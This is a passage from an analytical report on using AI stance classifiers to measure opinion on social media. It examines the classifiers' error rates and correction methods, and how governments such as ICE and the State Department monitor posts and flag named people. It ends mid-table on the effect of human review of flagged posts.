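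The formula also implies that classification errors distort trends. For Llama 3.3 in the vaccine study, sensitivity to opposition was 0.93 and specificity works out at about 0.70. The corrected share of opposition would be about 32% in a month when the model labelled 50% of posts "against", and about 16% in a month when it labelled 40%. If the error rates held steady, the graph overstated how much opposition there was and understated how much it changed.

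The model's error rates probably did not hold steady, because it was much worse on some posts than on others. It assigned a side to about three quarters of the posts that the human readers thought had none. A month full of vaccine headlines would therefore raise measured opposition, and usually measured support too, even if nobody had changed their view.

### When the words change

New slang can have the same effect. Suppose opposition stays at 20%, but opponents adopt a nickname for the vaccine that the classifier has never seen, so it catches 60% of them instead of 80%. Measured opposition falls from 24% to 20%, and a weekly briefing would report a drop of a sixth. Measured opposition can also rise if supporters start repeating an opposition slogan to mock it. If the classifier takes them literally and its specificity falls from 0.9 to 0.85, measured opposition rises from 24% to 28%.

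Vocabulary also determines which posts are collected. Gyawali and colleagues did not search for "jab" or "shot", but *Topics in Antivax and Provax Discourse* did. If half of the 200 opponents in the example switched to a word that wasn't on the search list, the collection would contain 100 opponents among 900 posts, or 11%. The correction formula can't recover the missing opponents because it only adjusts for mistakes on collected posts.

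Deletions can distort a trend too. *Topics in Antivax and Provax Discourse* began retrieving tweets from a published list in February 2021 and found that 26% to 40% of those from March and April 2020 were no longer available, compared with 11% to 13% of those from February and March 2021. If opponents of vaccination lost a larger share of their posts than supporters did, for instance through account suspensions, opposition would look lower in the early months than it had been and would appear to grow.

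Classifiers that rely on contacts and retweets have a similar weakness. Joseph and colleagues give the example of Rick Scott, a US senator from Florida who posted in favour of masks early in the pandemic but mixed support with criticism some months later, so a retweet of him no longer meant the same thing.

The remedy for biased totals is to keep labelling some posts by hand. In *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, Hopkins and King (2010) pointed out that a classifier can do well on single documents and still produce biased totals, and they proposed estimating the totals directly. People label a few hundred posts, and software records how often certain word combinations appear in each category. It then calculates which mixture of categories would produce the frequencies found in the whole collection. If "forced" and "side effects" appear together in 10%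 of the hand-labelled opposing posts, 1% of the other labelled posts and 2.8% of the whole collection, then about 20% of the collection is opposed. The real method uses many combinations at once.

This method also suits public bodies because it yields a percentage without flagging any of the unlabelled posts, so there is no list of opponents to misuse. Its weakness is that it assumes opponents in the labelled set write like opponents in the rest of the collection. Changing slang breaks that assumption unless someone keeps labelling recent posts.

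*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck, Stewart and Wei, 2023) introduces design-based supervised learning, which uses a hand-labelled sample to correct a classifier's figures. An analyst picks the sample at random, with known probabilities, and measures how far off the classifier is on those posts. If the classifier flags 24% of them and human readers flag 20%, the analyst subtracts four percentage points from the classifier's figure for the whole collection. Because the posts are picked at random, the corrected figure is right on average, however bad the classifier is and whatever causes its errors, including new slang. Egami and colleagues found that skipping this correction could seriously bias research results even when the labels were 80% to 90% accurate.

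An agency that wants one national figure could nearly do without the classifier. Hand-labelling 500 random posts, without using the software, would give an estimate of 20%, plus or minus 3.5 points. Also running the example's classifier over a very large collection would reduce the margin to about 3.0 points, or 2.6 if the analyst used the hand labels to decide how much weight to give the classifier. A classifier that was right 96% of the time would reduce it to about 1.8 points.

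Few stance counts come with enough hand-labeled posts to use these methods properly. The vaccine study has 500 for a ten-year period, or about four a month, which is far too few to show whether the model's error rates changed in 2021. Hand labels also record perceived stance, so a correction can at best estimate the share of posts that careful readers would judge to be opposed.

### Who is posting

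Most people never post about a given subject. Joseph and colleagues had 15,160 valid Twitter handles from their survey respondents. About half of the accounts had ever tweeted, and about 9% had tweeted about vaccines. Those who tweeted about Donald Trump did so 146 times each on average, so a plain count of tweets gives the most weight to the people who tweet most. The survey sample is also limited because only 14% of respondents offered a handle.

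The largest gap is undecided people, whom stance labels mostly miss. In the survey, 44% of respondents were unvaccinated but did not say they were "extremely likely" or "extremely unlikely" to get vaccinated. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, likewise found in a July poll that more adults were unsure about common vaccine myths than definitely believed them. Vaccination campaigns are largely aimed at these people, so a health agency learns least from a stance count about the group it most wants to reach.

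People seem to tweet mostly once they have made up their minds, which weakens the argument for using tweets as an early warning. Joseph and colleagues therefore suggest that surveys may be the better guide to where opinion is heading, and tweets to what the most vocal people think at a given moment. Rumours are different, because a survey can't ask about a rumour that nobody has noticed.

Where tweets and survey answers differed, the tweets consistently leaned liberal (in favour of masks, vaccines and lockdowns and against Trump). Joseph and colleagues think that people on a left-leaning site may have held back less liberal views. The site, now called X, has since changed owners, and its lean may have changed too. Llama 3.3 erred in the other direction on vaccines and overestimated opposition, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

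Opinion on lockdowns may be too complicated to measure by counting stances. For 61% of the lockdown tweets, neither of the two readers was very confident of the stance, and they agreed poorly on those tweets (0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect). One reason was mixed signals in the tweets. For example, about 6% of the lockdown tweets mentioned homeschooling, and most of those came from exhausted parents, many of whom still supported the need for lockdowns.

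The choice of platform also affects the results. Insecurity Insight's *Tracking Aid Narratives on Social Media* (2026) covers a week of Ebola discussion in the Democratic Republic of Congo in June 2026. About 82% of the posts were on X, but 77% of the comments were on Facebook, so an analyst who counted only posts would mostly be measuring X. EARS had the same problem on a larger scale. Twitter supplied 98% of its Congolese posts and Facebook less than 1%, whereas Facebook accounted for 86% of the online activity that AIRA tracked across Africa in October 2025. EARS also collected about 29 million posts from the UK but only 185,000 from Congo, although Congo has more people.

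Even on one platform, the result depends on what the analyst counts. In the Reddit study by Koyama and colleagues, posts opposing data centres drew far more comments than posts supporting them, but the share of votes that were upvotes did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Elections give the best evidence that counting can work, because the counts can be checked against a real result. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (2025) describes a study by Bayrak and colleagues of Turkey's 2018 presidential election, which inferred people's stances from whom they retweeted. Of the four ways the researchers tried to turn the counts into a prediction, two beat traditional polls, one using social similarities between cities and the other using past election results. Simple counting did worse. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single election, and one of the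 two successful methods relied on real votes. An analyst can use past votes to see how a city's posters differ from its voters, but would have to run a survey to make a similar comparison for doubts about a new vaccine.

### Where names come in

Monitoring opinion in aggregate doesn't require names, but the systems that do it usually handle them at some stage. EARS guessed an author's sex from the name and biography on the account. White and colleagues say that identifying individuals may conflict with privacy principles in public health, and the platform's public dashboard shows only anonymised totals. They also see promise in looking for "narrative amplifiers", the users or communities that spread a story, but warn that this would have to be weighed against privacy. Looking for amplifiers would begin to monitor individuals, because it means examining particular accounts.

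The subject matter also tends to widen. EARS had a topic for "civil unrest" alongside symptoms and vaccines. In May 2026, AIRA (2026) reported talk of corruption in the Ebola response, and anger in Kenya over isolation centres and alleged agreements with the United States. A health agency has good reason to listen to such complaints, but they are political opinions. In April 2025, the WHO published ethical guidance on social listening that aims to protect human rights before, during and after emergencies, according to University of Zurich's *IBME Team Members Lead the Development of Just-Released WHO Guidance* (2025).

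The British government's Counter Disinformation Unit, set up in 2019, is a useful test of the boundary. During the pandemic it looked for false claims about Covid-19. On 2 June 2023 the Telegraph reported that ministers had used a secret unit to curb dissent over lockdowns. According to Wikipedia's *Counter disinformation unit*, the unit monitored prominent critics of the pandemic response and commissioned reports from Logically, an AI company.

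The UK government replied a week later with its *Fact Sheet on the CDU and RRU*. It said that the unit had never monitored individuals, did not monitor political debate, and anonymised data "wherever possible". It also said that the unit referred a post to a platform only if the post posed a demonstrable risk to public health, safety or national security and appeared to break the platform's rules, and that the platform then decided what to do. The unit never referred posts by journalists, politicians or parties, according to the government. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch disputes this account of the remit in *Fact checking the Government’s ‘fact sheet’ on the Counter Disinformation Unit* (2023), which argues that the unit's own reports show it went beyond disinformation.

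The two sides may disagree less about the facts than about how to describe them. The fact sheet also covers the Rapid Response Unit, a media-monitoring team that sent its summaries to the Counter Disinformation Unit until the team closed in August 2022. The government accepts that these summaries sometimes named people, as examples of how the media was covering an issue, but says that nobody catalogued or cross-referenced the summaries in a way that could identify an individual. Even if the civil servant who wrote such a summary had no interest in the person named, it would still be a government document linking that person to an opinion, and anyone with access could search it by name. The government's own statements therefore establish that it collected public posts, named some people in summaries and referred some posts to platforms, but the claim that it set out to silence critics remains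 an allegation.

None of this requires a stance classifier. A report on "narratives" needs examples, and those examples were written by particular people. Joseph and colleagues dealt with this problem by publishing only paraphrases of tweets and by doing the labelling themselves instead of showing the tweets to crowd workers. A government unit could do much the same, although it would need the original wording of any post it referred to a platform.

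The government renamed its Counter Disinformation Unit the National Security Online Information Team in November 2023. A minister, Viscount Camrose, defended the unit the following February against questions about its transparency, according to Global Government Forum's *UK minister defends government’s rebranded Counter Disinformation Unit* (2024). Shortly before the 2024 general election, Big Brother Watch's *Government’s secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* reported that government referrals to platforms had fallen 95% since the group published its investigation. The group credits its own campaign, though the end of the pandemic probably explains part of the drop.

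## Government monitoring of named people

In two American programmes, officials use posts to find particular people, which goes further than the British government says its unit went. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully, pays contractors to find posts about the agency and identify some of the writers. The State Department and ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), examine the posts of foreign students and other visa holders for grounds to cancel their visas.

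Government documents cover some of the steps between a post and an arrest, and officials have described others under oath. The only evidence for the rest is press reporting, often based on unnamed officials, or plaintiffs' allegations in a lawsuit. Nobody has shown that either programme runs a stance classifier in the strict sense, although ICE asked for something close to one.

### ICE and posts about ICE

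In its procurement text, ICE said that threats against its leaders, staff and buildings had grown over the previous two years. It said much of this had begun on social media and had since spread to physical attacks on its facilities and employees' homes. It wanted a contractor to monitor "all social media activities" in real time, report imminent threats at once and deliver a report every morning, even when there was nothing to report. According to the contract database HigherGov, companies had until 6 January 2025 to reply, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office.

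Each month the contractor would also list the personal information, such as addresses and phone numbers, that a stranger could find online about ICE's leaders and their families, so that ICE could try to remove it.

The contractor would also score "social media sentiment" as positive, neutral or negative, by time of day, week or month. Its daily, weekly and monthly reports would give the number of negative references to ICE, with separate totals for threats against leaders, staff and facilities. The Intercept, which reported the plan in February 2025, pointed out that a post critical of ICE, or even hostile to it, is legal.

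Tone is a poor guide to stance here too. A post such as "Lovely morning, the whole street came out and the vans had to turn round" sounds cheerful but opposes ICE. ICE did not define a "negative reference", so a contractor could count unhappy posts, critical posts or both.

ICE evidently distinguishes criticism from threats, since it asked for separate totals. The best reason to count criticism as well is that a sudden rise in hostility might signal trouble for an office, and a daily total would show that rise without naming anyone.

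Once the contractor judged a post to be a threat, it would try to identify the writer. ICE wanted it to search the writer's earlier posts for "a proclivity for violence", provide psychological profiles, locate people more precisely than ordinary location tags allow, and use facial recognition to match accounts across platforms. Within 24 hours it would report whatever it could find of the person's full name, date of birth, Social Security number, addresses, employer, vehicle registration and criminal record. If it could not fully identify the person, it would report partial information, such as part of a name, a possible school and possible relatives.

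On paper, then, someone who only criticises ICE is counted in a total and stays anonymous. But the contractor also had to watch for "disruptions" to ICE operations, a word that could cover a blockade or a peaceful protest. One sign that a person might carry out a threat was "empathy or affiliation with a group which has violent tendencies". A contractor that applied this description to many groups could build a detailed file on someone whose own post was a bad joke.

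ICE set limits on the contractor, which could read only publicly accessible sources and could not contact the people it monitored or impersonate anyone. The contractor also had to explain how it had identified a person, and the government could audit its work. Some of ICE's other requests seem hard to reconcile with these limits. ICE wanted the content of deleted messages and a way to tell which websites a person had visited before making a threat, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn a person's browsing history from public pages.

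ICE set no accuracy requirement for the sentiment scores or the threat labels. The contractor would write its own quality control plan and submit it within 15 business days of winning the contract.

The programme predates the second Trump administration. The Intercept found the 2025 text nearly identical to one that ICE published in 2020, which led to a $5.5 million contract with Barbaricum, a defence and intelligence contractor in Washington. The 2025 text still listed Vine, a video service that closed in 2017, as a required source. The Intercept also reported that ICE had used Giant Oak software to look for "derogatory" posts about the United States when making immigration decisions, under both the first Trump administration and Biden's. DHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2023), a form that the department's privacy office uses to review new projects, lists Giant Oak's search tool as an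 ICE project.

### From the contract to the visit

The rest of the evidence on ICE comes more from press reports. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) reports that the final work statement, dated 28 May 2025, named nine platforms, including Facebook, X, Reddit and Bluesky. The contractor would flag negative references every day and could track a user's emotions, topics and posting frequency for months. According to YAC News, the contractor would rate posts "about the agency" as positive, neutral or negative. Maxwell (2026), in *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users*, describes the same task as classifying posts as positive or negative "toward the agency". The first would be sentiment classification, and the second would be stance classification with ICE as the target.

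In September 2025 ICE gave the work to Amivero, a small company in Virginia, under a contract worth up to $8,186,089 over three years, according to HigherGov's record. The record shows an average of about 16 full-time staff. If they covered nights and weekends, only three or four would be working at any moment, so software must do most of the sorting. The work statement describes what ICE asked for, but not what Amivero delivered or how it scores posts.

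In August 2025, between the final work statement and the award, ICE approved a privacy assessment of its online protective work. The Christian Science Monitor and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, drew attention to it in an investigation published on 1 December 2026. According to YAC News, ICE stated in the assessment that every tool in the two units involved runs searches built on "threat-based keywords". That is much narrower than monitoring all social media activity, and may mean that ICE's privacy staff cut the plan back before the contract began. But the assessment also allows one of the units, the Office of Professional Responsibility, to run ad hoc searches on members of the public. ICE does not notify the people it records, and under the assessment they can avoid collection only by not posting or by restricting who can see their posts.

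A keyword search for "ICE" near "killed" would find threats, but it would also find "Somebody is going to get killed if ICE keeps driving like this outside the school." Whoever reads the results has to tell the two apart.

The Office of Professional Responsibility investigates misconduct by ICE's own employees, and Techdirt's *ICE Office Of Professional Responsibility Ditches ICE Oversight* (2026) criticises it for pursuing the agency's critics instead. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026 that the office had coordinated much of ICE's campaign against online critics, and that its contractors wrote daily reports and dossiers on people they flagged. YAC News says the Journal drew on federal documents, contractors and former agents. Raw Story's *ICE builds round-the-clock hunt to unmask online accounts saying 'naughty' things* (2026), which summarises the same investigation, adds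 that contractors flag posts that ICE considers a threat to its agents "or its mission". If that is accurate, the category is much wider than threats to people. Another summary, Talking Points Memo's *REVEALED*, reports that DHS has used administrative and grand jury subpoenas to identify account holders, with mixed success.

Some people then get a visit from federal agents. Paigelynn Gonyea, who makes online videos in New York, was working at a polling site in June 2026 when two ICE agents approached her. Maxwell, citing the Monitor, says they handed her a written warning about a post identifying the agent who had fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis. They asked her to delete the post and sign the notice, and she refused. DHS later alleged that she had published the agent's home address, which she denies. She has reportedly not been charged. *When ICE Chills Speech* (Calvert, 2026) discusses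 Streever v. Mullin, a lawsuit over such warnings, which ICE delivers by hand and which refer to federal laws against threats.

None of this reporting shows how ICE found Gonyea's post. Amivero's software may have flagged it, or a colleague of the agent may have seen it and complained. Gonyea has filed a public records request for the evidence behind the warning, and the records might show which happened.

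DHS denies that it is suppressing speech. It has said that its subpoenas came from investigations into threats against ICE officers and doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them to harassment), and that it respects civil liberties and does not conduct mass surveillance. According to the department, since Trump's return, assaults on officers have risen by 1,300%, vehicle attacks by 3,200% and death threats by 8,000%. An 8,000% rise could be an increase from 2 to 162 or from 100 to 8,100, and the department would not give the annual number of death threats when reporters asked. Officers may well be in more danger than before, but nobody outside DHS can judge from these figures how much more.

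Lauren Regan, a civil rights lawyer who has represented several people investigated over their posts, told the Journal that the cases she had seen involved rude remarks and "nothing that comes close to true threats". Her clients are not a random sample, and people who did make threats might not go to a civil liberties lawyer. Mary Ellen Callahan, DHS's chief privacy officer under an earlier administration and later a senior official there under Biden, told the Monitor that threats to officers could not justify collecting personal information wholesale. Callahan's objection seems stronger than Regan's because it holds even if most of the threats are real, since an agency can investigate a threat without counting everyone else's complaints.

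Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) reports, based on procurement records, that ICE also bought monitoring software from Zignal Labs through a reseller, Carahsoft, under a five-year, $5.7 million contract. The records show the purchase, but the claim that ICE will use the software to target immigrants for political speech comes from critics.

In October 2025 ICE published a draft contract, *Lead Development and Open-Source Intelligence / Social Media Contract* (2025), for analysts to help identify and locate people for deportation. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS solicits investigation and analytical services to support ICE operations* (2025) quotes the aim as obtaining details such as addresses, vehicles and associates. *$100 Million ICE “Intelligence” Program is a Domestic Secret Police Agency* (Stanley, 2026) describes a plan for 142 contract analysts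 who would look for threats and relationships in large collections of data. Stanley, who works for the American Civil Liberties Union, finds the plan dangerously vague. The published descriptions of the two plans don't mention labelling opinions, so they are weak evidence of stance monitoring. The plans would, however, give ICE more analysts and data for finding someone once it had a name.

### Catch and Revoke

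Most of what is public about the State Department's programme is in court papers. In UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in New York in May 2026, the United Auto Workers and two other unions allege that the State Department and DHS search noncitizens' posts for opinions the government dislikes and then punish the people who wrote them. The case is going ahead after a judge's ruling, according to *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* (Femia, 2026), which is written for the plaintiffs' side. The complaint gives only the unions' account, but its footnotes cite cables, public statements and testimony that officials gave in July 2025 in an earlier case, AAUP v. Rubio, so readers can separate many of the facts from the unions' conclusions.

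The government's authority comes partly from its wide discretion over visas. The State Department's manual allows officials to revoke a visa when they only suspect that the holder is ineligible, or "in other situations where warranted". The Secretary of State can also make someone deportable by finding that their presence might have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences". On his first day back in office, Trump ordered officials to ensure that foreigners in the country "do not bear hostile attitudes" towards its culture, government or founding principles. Nine days later he issued an order on antisemitism. Two State Department officials testified that the White House adviser Stephen Miller and a deputy then held at least a dozen meetings with their department and DHS about student visas.

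The name "Catch and Revoke" appears in the title of a government cable of 28 February 2025, but the evidence that the programme used AI comes from press reports. Axios reported in March 2025, citing senior State Department officials, that the programme included "AI-assisted reviews" of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. It also reported that officials had already examined 100,000 people in the database of foreign students and exchange visitors. In April NBC News reported that a DHS task force was using tools to search the social media histories of about 1.5 million foreign students.

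The unions allege surveillance on a larger scale, covering every visa holder in the country. They argue from capacity, citing evidence that the government's tools could process the posts of all 55 million people who hold American visas. The UAW and its allies also quote a government statement that software can do what manual searches could not. That statement comes from ICE's justification for buying a product from one company, Penlink, and does not show that anyone used the product on students.

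The sworn testimony mostly describes people reading posts. Early in 2025 DHS set up a "Tiger Team" of analysts borrowed from units that normally work on counterterrorism, cybercrime and trade. Peter Hatch, a senior ICE intelligence official, testified that the team "was formed to look at protestors" and met daily, and that a normal unit could not have handled the work. The team's reports could lead to an arrest, as in the case of Badar Khan Suri, a postdoctoral fellow at Georgetown University.

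| Step | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | ICE's investigative branch gave the analysts thousands of names | Sworn testimony (Hatch) |
| Search | Analysts examined social media and other public sources | Sworn testimony (Hatch) |
| Report | The report on Khan Suri concluded that he "appears to post pro-Palestinian content" | Report quoted from sworn testimony (Hatch) |
| Referral | DHS sent some of its reports to the State Department | Sworn testimony (Hatch and others) |
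| Decision | Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, found Khan Suri deportable | Sworn testimony about Rubio's memorandum (John Armstrong, a State Department official) |
| Revocation | The State Department cancelled his visa | The unions' allegation |
| Arrest | Immigration agents arrested him outside his home | Press reporting |
| Public reason | DHS accused him of "actively spreading Hamas propaganda and promoting antisemitism" | Government statement on X |

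The analyst's conclusion is a user-level inference because it assigns a person a side on a target, and the word "appears" shows that it records perceived stance. Its target also differs from that of the public accusation, which matters because someone can support Palestinians and oppose Hamas. Hatch testified that analysts might note phrases such as "Hamas is right" or "Free Palestine". The first endorses an organisation that the United States classes as terrorist, but the second may not. A report that put both under one heading would make the same mistake as a programme that counted critics of vaccine mandates as opponents of vaccines.

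According to the unions, the analysts started with names and then read the posts, so a person may have first drawn attention for some other reason. Who compiled the list, and how, could affect the outcome more than any software. DHS did not act on every report. It examined thousands of people, and the unions name six against whom it took enforcement action.

Rubio has defended the revocations as a response to conduct. In March 2025 he described students on visas who vandalise universities, harass other students and take over buildings, and said that "we're going to take away your visa". A government has a strong case for refusing to host people who do such things, and officers may find evidence of it in their posts. But Rubio also said that the policy reached people who support "movements that run counter to the foreign policy of the United States", which is an objection to their opinions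 rather than their conduct. When the unions sued, a State Department spokesperson defended the revocations as protection against threats to citizens' safety and against "anti-American, pro-terrorist, and antisemitic hate".

On 14 October 2025 the State Department revoked six people's visas over comments about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and published examples of the posts on X. This is the best-documented case of someone losing a visa over a post, because the department itself publicly linked the posts to the revocations.

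The department now routinely checks visa applicants' social media, which Armstrong called "a goldmine of information". In a cable of 25 March 2025, published by a journalist, it told consular officers to refer certain student and exchange visa applicants for a "mandatory social media check". These included anyone who had held such a visa in the United States between 7 October 2023 and 31 August 2024, the period of the campus protests over Gaza, whether or not they had protested. The department announced checks for all student and exchange applicants in June 2025, and for skilled workers on H-1B visas and their dependants that December.

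### The 2026 green-card guidance

Applicants for green cards (permanent residence) face a similar test. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, the DHS agency that decides their applications, issued guidance on political views in March 2026. The unions quote a New York Times report on the training materials, so the evidence is press reporting of an internal document. The materials instruct officers to treat a history of "endorsing, promoting or supporting anti-American views", or of backing antisemitic terrorism, ideologies or groups, as "overwhelmingly negative". Officers should look particularly at activity on campuses after the Hamas attack of 2023.

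The guidance's example posts include one showing a map of Israel with the country's name crossed out and "Palestine" written in its place, and another with the words "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine".

The two posts take different positions. The map rejects Israel as a state, and many people would read that as hostile to the Jews who live there. The slogan accuses Israel of terror, which someone could do while accepting that Israel should exist. If the target is the conduct of the Israeli government, both posts are probably "against". If the target is Jewish people or the United States, neither post states a position, and a careful annotator would need more evidence before choosing one. The materials present both posts as examples of antisemitic or anti-American activity, which fixes the target before an officer reads anything else by the applicant.

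An officer can work from these examples without software, but someone could easily give them to a language model as instructions, and it would then apply the same definition to any number of accounts.

### What is not public

The public does not know which AI models either programme uses, how often they are wrong, or whether any of them labels stance. At a press conference in March 2025 Rubio refused to discuss how officials identified people because "obviously we're looking for more people". That is a real reason to keep search terms secret, since people could avoid them, but a poor reason to withhold an error rate, which would not help anyone escape notice. The rate may not exist, because measuring it requires hand-labelled posts and ICE did not ask for any in its procurement text.

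The little that is known about the tools suggests a mixture of methods.

| Supplier | Buyer | What the tool or service labels or finds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amivero | ICE | Posts positive, neutral or negative about ICE, and threats | Work statement, as YAC News and Maxwell report it |
| Giant Oak | ICE | "Derogatory" posts about the United States | Press reporting by The Intercept |
| Fivecast | Customs and Border Protection, part of DHS | "Sentiment and emotion" | Press reporting, cited by the UAW |
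| Penlink | ICE | Patterns in data and links between people | ICE document, quoted by the UAW |
| Zignal Labs | ICE | Not public | Procurement records, as Jacobin reports them |

Giant Oak's "derogatory" label comes closest to stance classification, with the United States as the target, but the public evidence does not show whether the software labeled the post or only found it for an officer to judge. The term "AI-assisted reviews", used for the checks of students' accounts, is even vaguer and could describe either a model that classifies people as Hamas supporters or a program that translates posts and sorts them by date.

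### A file that its subject could read

The case of John Catt, a British peace campaigner born in 1925, is much better documented because he obtained the entries police had made about him. Catt often joined demonstrations against a factory in Brighton that made weapons components. Some of the other protesters committed crimes. Police arrested Catt twice for obstructing the highway, but no court ever convicted him of anything.

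In March 2010 Catt asked the police for the information they held on him, as data protection law entitled him to do. They gave him 66 entries from a national database on extremism, covering protests between 2005 and 2009. Officers had recorded his name and attendance, and sometimes his appearance or what he was doing, which was often sketching the scene. Some entries placed him at unrelated events, including a trade union conference. Most of the entries came from records about other people and mentioned him in passing.

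The police argued that the records helped them assess the risk of disorder, investigate offences and study how the protest group organised itself. These are reasonable aims when policing a group with a criminal fringe, but they do not explain why the police needed to keep notes on a man in his eighties who sketched at protests. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2019. The police did not use a classifier, and the entries did not state his opinions, though anyone reading a list of the protests could work them out.

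Catt could challenge his file because he knew enough to ask for it. ICE's contractor must search without revealing ICE's involvement, and the agency does not notify the people it records. Most would have no reason to ask for their files unless, like Gonyea, they had met the agents.

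## What happens when people are flagged wrongly

People who never see their files can't correct mistakes in them. The number of people listed by mistake depends on the classifier's error rates and, even more, on how rare the targeted stance is.

The classifier from the earlier examples has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Suppose someone runs it on a million posts, 1% of which express the stance it is meant to detect.

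| | Holds the stance | Does not hold it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 99,000 | 107,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 891,000 | 893,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 107,000 flags, 8,000 are correct, a precision of about 7%. The same classifier had a precision of 67% when a fifth of the posts held the stance. Now only one post in 100 does, and wrongly flagging 10% of the other 99 produces far more wrong flags than right ones.

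An analyst who knows the error rates can still use the earlier formula to calculate the true rate of 1% from the 10.7% of posts flagged, but no formula can show which entries on the list are wrong.

In general,

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Better sensitivity barely helps, since a classifier that caught all 10,000 posts would still have a precision of only 9%. Specificity matters far more, and it would have to reach about 0.992 for half the flags to be right and about 0.999 for nine in ten. Showing that a classifier is that good takes a lot of hand-labelling. Even after no wrong flags on 3,000 posts without the stance, an operator could only be fairly confident that its specificity was 0.999 or higher. The whole test set in the 2016 competition had 1,249 tweets.

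An operator can also set the software to flag only the clearest cases. If that cut sensitivity to 0.3 and raised specificity to 0.999, the list would have 3,000 correct flags and 990 wrong ones, a precision of 75%. It would miss 7,000 posts, which may be acceptable to an agency that needs only some names. This setting works only if the software's high-confidence classifications tend to be correct.

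### From posts to people

Agencies that monitor individuals usually look at many posts by each person, and each post is another chance for a mistake. Suppose specificity is 0.99, which gives a tenth as many false flags as before, and someone has written 100 harmless posts. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. It is about 10% for someone with 10 posts and over 99% for someone with 500. If a single flag is enough to open a file, anyone who posts a lot will probably have a file.

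Software that misclassifies one of a person's posts will tend to misclassify similar posts by that person, so its errors are not independent. Someone who makes sarcastic jokes about a minister will make more of them, and a nurse who quotes vaccine rumours to rebut them may do it every week.

Suppose the classifier makes no mistakes on 90 people out of 100 and wrongly flags 10% of the posts of the other 10, who may share a dialect or a sense of humour. Overall specificity is still 0.99, and the average is still one false flag per person. But only about 10 people get a false flag, instead of 63, and each of them gets about ten.

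When errors cluster on ten people, most others are better off, but those ten are much worse off. An agency might try to limit the harm by looking only at people with three or more flagged posts. If errors were independent, this rule would cut the share of harmless people on the list from 63% to about 8%. When errors cluster, it removes almost none of them, because nearly all of the ten have at least three flags. Their files would also look convincing, since ten flagged posts suggest a settled opinion, even though the classifier may have made the same mistake each time.

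### Which posts software misreads

Niu and Zhang, whose June 2026 paper introduced a complexity index for stance, offer the most detailed evidence on what makes a post hard to classify. They score each pairing of a text and a target from 0 to 4 on seven questions. Four of these ask whether the text names the target, whether it is mainly about the target, whether a reader needs background knowledge, and whether a reader needs the rest of the conversation. The other three concern indirect expression such as sarcasm, mixed or vague positions, and a tone that clashes with the stance. The index is

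complexity = 0.65 × (average score / 4) + 0.35 × (highest score / 4)

The highest score has its own term in the index because one severe difficulty can make the label wrong. A scorer might give the sarcastic post about the longer school year ("Bravo, minister. Our children were getting far too much sleep.") 4 for indirectness, 4 for the clash of tone, 3 for not naming the target, and 2, 2, 1 and 1 for the rest. The average of 2.43 contributes 0.39 and the highest score contributes 0.35, so the index is 0.74, which is in the range where models do worst.

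Niu and Zhang tested older models, up to GPT-4o, on the 2016 tweets and on a second collection, VAST, which covers many more topics. On posts that took a side, accuracy was 76% when the index was below 0.45, 61% when it was between 0.45 and 0.70, and 32% when it was above 0.70. The last figure is rough because it comes from only 131 posts. The table shows accuracy on the 2016 tweets at the two ends of four of the scales.

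| Source of difficulty | Accuracy, low difficulty | Accuracy, high difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The text does not name the target | 91% | 61% |
| The text is mainly about something else | 89% | 63% |
| The reader needs background knowledge | 77% | 55% |
| The reader needs the rest of the conversation | 75% | 60% |

Language models also produced the difficulty scores. GPT-4o-mini scored all the posts, without predicting stances at the same time. Two other models scored a sample of 200, and their scores largely agreed with GPT-4o-mini's (0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). No human has checked the difficulty scale, so the three models might make the same mistakes.

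Models tend to label the hardest posts "none", so these are mostly not the posts that get people flagged wrongly. In the hardest group of the 2016 set, 68 of the 87 opposing tweets were labelled "none". The skew towards "against" on easier tweets has shrunk. In the band where GPT-4o-mini chose "against" for 81% of tweets, GPT-4o chose it for 51%. But newer models still often assign a side to neutral posts, and this error puts uninvolved people on lists.

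Niu and Zhang also found that the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy grew as posts became harder, and that confident mistakes were most troublesome on posts of medium difficulty. So flagging only the software's confident classifications is a weaker safeguard than it seems. They suggest using the index to triage posts instead, with calibration checks for those of medium difficulty and abstention, more context or human review for the hard ones.

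Sarcastic posts often leave out context too. Sucu and colleagues give the example "Great, another tax cut for the rich—just what we needed!" Most readers would take this as opposition, but only because they assume that few people cheer for the rich in those words. Even without sarcasm, stance is hard to classify when the target is only implied, as in the exhausted parents' tweets about lockdown. Joseph and colleagues labelled one that retweeted a study finding that staying at home with children is more stressful than going to work.

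Gligorić and colleagues tested models on posts that repeat hate speech in order to condemn it. GPT-4, which has since been replaced, mistook the quoted words for the writer's own 20% of the time. In all three models they tested, posts misread in this way were significantly more likely to be labelled as hate speech or misinformation. A monitoring system that passes posts from one program to the next could carry a mistake forward in the same way, and the final report would not show where it began.

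### When a person checks every flag

The usual reply is that software only suggests and a person decides. There is a good case for this. Doctors use screening tests that are wrong about most of the people they flag, because a more accurate follow-up test clears the healthy ones. An agency looking for threats would read 107,000 posts instead of a million and still see 8,000 of the 10,000 that matter. If readers discard the wrong flags and keep no record of them, the harm may be small.

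How well this works depends almost entirely on how many wrong flags the reviewers reject. Suppose they confirm 7,600 (95%) of the correct flags in the example.

| Share of wrong flags that reviewers reject | Wrong flags left | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|
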